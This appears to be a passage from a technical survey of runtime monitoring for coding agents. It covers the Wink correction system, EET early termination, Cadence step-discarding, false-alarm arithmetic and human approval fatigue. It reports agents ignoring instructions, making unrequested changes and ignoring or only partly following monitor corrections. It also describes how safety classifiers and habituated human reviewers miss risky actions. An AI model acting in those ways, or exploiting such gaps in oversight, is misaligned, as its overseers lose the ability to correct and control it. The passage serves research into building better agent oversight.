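A language model then classified about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use and flagged at least one of these problems in 29 per cent of them.

| Problem | All sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
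|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Infinite loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Tool-call failure | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Opus 4.5 followed instructions better but got into loops more often. The researchers required at least 80 per cent of the classifier's flags to be right. The first row covers every kind of ignored instruction, so it would include overruns.

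During a session, Wink works in four steps:

1. At a fixed interval (every five steps in one of the experiments), the harness sends the session so far to the monitor. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. The monitor reports whether it has found a misbehaviour and, if so, which class.
3. If it has, it writes a short correction made up of dos and don'ts.
4. After the agent's next action, the harness adds the correction to the conversation as a system reminder, a marked block of text that the model reads but the user doesn't see.

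In one session, the user told the agent to run a review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent collected the changes and read the code itself. Wink sent the agent a message naming the tool and the right setting, and the agent then ran the tool.

### How much the reminders helped

Nanda and colleagues collected 10,554 sessions in which Wink had stepped in. A second language model read the next fifteen steps and judged whether the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress. By that measure, the agent recovered in 91 per cent of sessions with one correction and 79 per cent of those with several.

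These rates make the corrections look more effective than they probably were. If the first correction fails, Wink is likely to send another, which moves the session out of the one-correction group. Some agents would also have recovered without help, and the researchers saw cases where the agent fixed the problem before the correction arrived.

A separate experiment gives a better estimate because it ran the monitor on some sessions without sending corrections. The monitor flagged misbehaviour in 18.6 per cent of its checks in those sessions, compared with 15.1 per cent in sessions where it sent corrections. The corrections therefore prevented a little under a fifth of the flagged misbehaviour.

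The live trial ran Wink on half of all traffic for fifteen days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29 to 5.07 per cent. Sessions used 5.3 per cent fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2 per cent less often. Running time fell 4.3 per cent, but that could have been chance. These are small but useful gains for something users never notice, though the trial didn't measure whether the agents' code improved.

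### EET: ending a run by comparison with past ones

*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses monitoring to end runs instead. The name stands for "experience-driven early termination", and the experience is a store of short records from issues the agent has already solved. Each record contains a summary of the issue, the main steps towards the fix, and a confidence score with reasons. The researchers built the store from runs on 207 tasks outside the test set, keeping only the successful runs.

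When a new issue arrives, a program looks for the record with the most similar description and adds it to the prompt if the match is close enough. After every code change and every test run, the agent rates its confidence that its changes resolve the issue from 0 to 100, and the run ends if the score is above 90.

Some agents write several candidate patches and choose between them. For these agents, EET also scores each finished patch. The agent stops writing candidates if a patch scores above 90, because that patch is probably right, or below 40, because the issue is probably too hard.

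The researchers tested three agents with two models each on SWE-bench Verified. Cost fell by 32 per cent on average, and by at least 19 per cent in every combination. The share of tasks solved was never more than 0.2 percentage points lower, and rose in four of the six. One of the agents, Trae Agent, also ran with each half of the method switched off:

| Version of EET | Cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
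| Complete | −28% | No change |
| Early stopping without past records | −59% | −10.4 points |
| Past records without early stopping | +3% | +0.4 points |

So the saving came from stopping early, and the records kept the agent from stopping on a wrong patch. In tuning runs on 100 issues, lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 cut the number solved from 24 to 12.

EET did little about the long checking phase that follows a correct patch. With GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent made 13.0 model calls on the issues it solved, with or without EET, while its calls on unsolved issues fell from 16.4 to 13.8. Trae Agent saved mostly by writing fewer candidates, on average between 2.1 and 2.5 instead of three. (That doesn't fit the reported rate of early termination, about 11 per cent of issues. Stopping that few after the first of three patches would bring the average down only to about 2.8, so the rate probably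 leaves out some early stops.)

High confidence was useful but not safe to rely on. Patches with a confidence score above 90 passed the hidden tests in 64 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and model.

### Correcting a run or ending it

A monitor can rescue a run that is going wrong by sending the agent a correction, but the agent may ignore it. If the monitor ends the run instead, the agent can't ignore that, but the user loses any further progress the agent would have made if the monitor was wrong to step in.

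A middle course is to discard the agent's next step before it runs and make the agent propose another. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 bug-fixing tasks. Its monitor discards the step if the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, and otherwise lets the step run and adds advice. It first checks at step five. Each time it only gives advice, it waits two steps longer before the next check, up to a maximum of twenty. After discarding a step, it goes back to waiting five steps.

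| What the monitor could do | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no monitor) | 17.0% |
| Only advise | 35.0% |
| Only discard steps | 38.0% |
| Either | 42.3% |

Much of this gain probably came from the monitor's greater ability, since GPT-5.2 was supervising the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, the monitor told the agent which of two code paths contained the bug. When the agent was GPT-5-mini, which solved far more tasks than Gemini without a monitor, the gain was only 4.7 points.

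For the five-round review, a monitor that discards a proposed fifth review has the same effect as a `PreToolUse` hook. The monitor could also recognise a review that the agent starts writing as plain text, which the hook can't block. But like the hook, it would need the review log to count reviews reliably.

### Extra calls, delay and bad advice

Frequent checks use more tokens, and they help most in runs that are already failing. In a preliminary test, Wang and colleagues compared checking every three steps with checking every fifteen. On tasks that the agent had failed alone, checking every three steps raised the share solved from 14 to 24 per cent. On tasks it had solved alone, success was high at every interval, but frequent checks raised token use by half.

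Wink runs in the background to avoid delaying the agent, but its messages sometimes arrive too late. Making the agent wait for advice avoids this problem but slows the run. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured average waits of 6 to 40 seconds, depending on the model and benchmark.

Their study also shows that advice can harm a run that is going well. One version of their system asked a model for advice every five steps. The other asked only when fixed rules detected trouble, such as repeated actions or a skipped test phase. Across three agent models, the periodic version failed 16, 11 and 17 tasks that the agent had solved without a monitor. The rule-based version failed 2, 2 and 7. Some of these tasks might have failed on a second attempt even without a monitor, but that applies to both versions. Liu and colleagues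 argue that a model asked to diagnose a problem tends to find one. In one run, the agent had just opened the faulty code when the periodic advisor told it to keep looking for the bug.

A monitor that only sends messages is a weak way to enforce a cap, because its advice can be wrong and the agent doesn't always follow good advice. When Nanda and colleagues read a sample of sessions that hadn't recovered, they found that the agent had ignored Wink's correction in 37 per cent of them. If the sample is typical, that is about 6 per cent of all the sessions Wink tried to correct. With Cadence, the agent also rarely refused outright, doing so in 3 per cent of the 284 failed runs analysed. In another 39 per cent, it accepted sound advice but carried out only part of it, and in half of the failures the advice itself was wrong or too vague.

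### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if the failure it looks for is rare. Let π be the share of checks at which something really is wrong, d the share of those that the monitor flags, and f the share of healthy checks that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are false is then

(1 − π)f / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Tests of Claude Code's auto mode give realistic values for d and f. The mode uses a classifier to block risky actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of real requests and missed 17 per cent of "overeager" actions. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives the sample sizes as 10,000 requests and 52 overeager actions. With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere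 from about 9 to 30 per cent.

Suppose a monitor with these error rates makes 10,000 checks, and the agent is breaking its stopping rule at ten of them. The monitor catches about 8 of the ten. It also flags 0.4 per cent of the 9,990 checks at which the agent is following the rule, raising 40 more alarms. So 40 of the 48 alarms, or 83 per cent, are false. The table shows how the share of false alarms depends on the failure rate and on f, with d fixed at 83 per cent.

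| Checks with a real failure | False alarms if f = 0.4% | False alarms if f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% | 98% |

Long runs add to the problem because each check is another chance of a false alarm. A 60-step run with a check every five steps has twelve checks. If f is 5 per cent and the checks are independent, 46 per cent of healthy runs will set off at least one alarm.

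The harm from a false alarm depends on what the monitor does next. An unnecessary reminder may add a few steps. In the worked example, a monitor that ended the run at every alarm would stop about five healthy runs for each failing one. An alarm for a rare failure should therefore trigger a simple check first, such as counting the reviews in the log.

By the same arithmetic, a monitor can become less useful as agents improve. Suppose agents ignore instructions in 16 per cent of sessions, and 80 per cent of the monitor's alarms about this are right. If a better model ignored instructions in a tenth as many sessions and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about 25 per cent of the alarms would be right.

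### People as monitors

A harness can also pause the run until a person approves the next step. That person is also a monitor, who can miss problems and delay the run, and several recent studies suggest that people often don't read what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test that Hyrax describes, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937. The share that people blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it supports the company's decision to make the classifier the default.

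*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference could be due to chance. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) blamed time pressure, fatigue and too much information.

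Approval prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that script run.

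Reviewers of finished code may become less careful too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. The agents' code may have improved over the same period, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

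People seem to pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of an agent's proposed plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. A plan also gives the user more to disagree with, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

A review loop needs only one such decision. After the second clean review, the controller could show the user the results of all four reviews and ask whether to allow a fifth. If nobody answers, the controller should end the loop, because the stopping condition has already been met.
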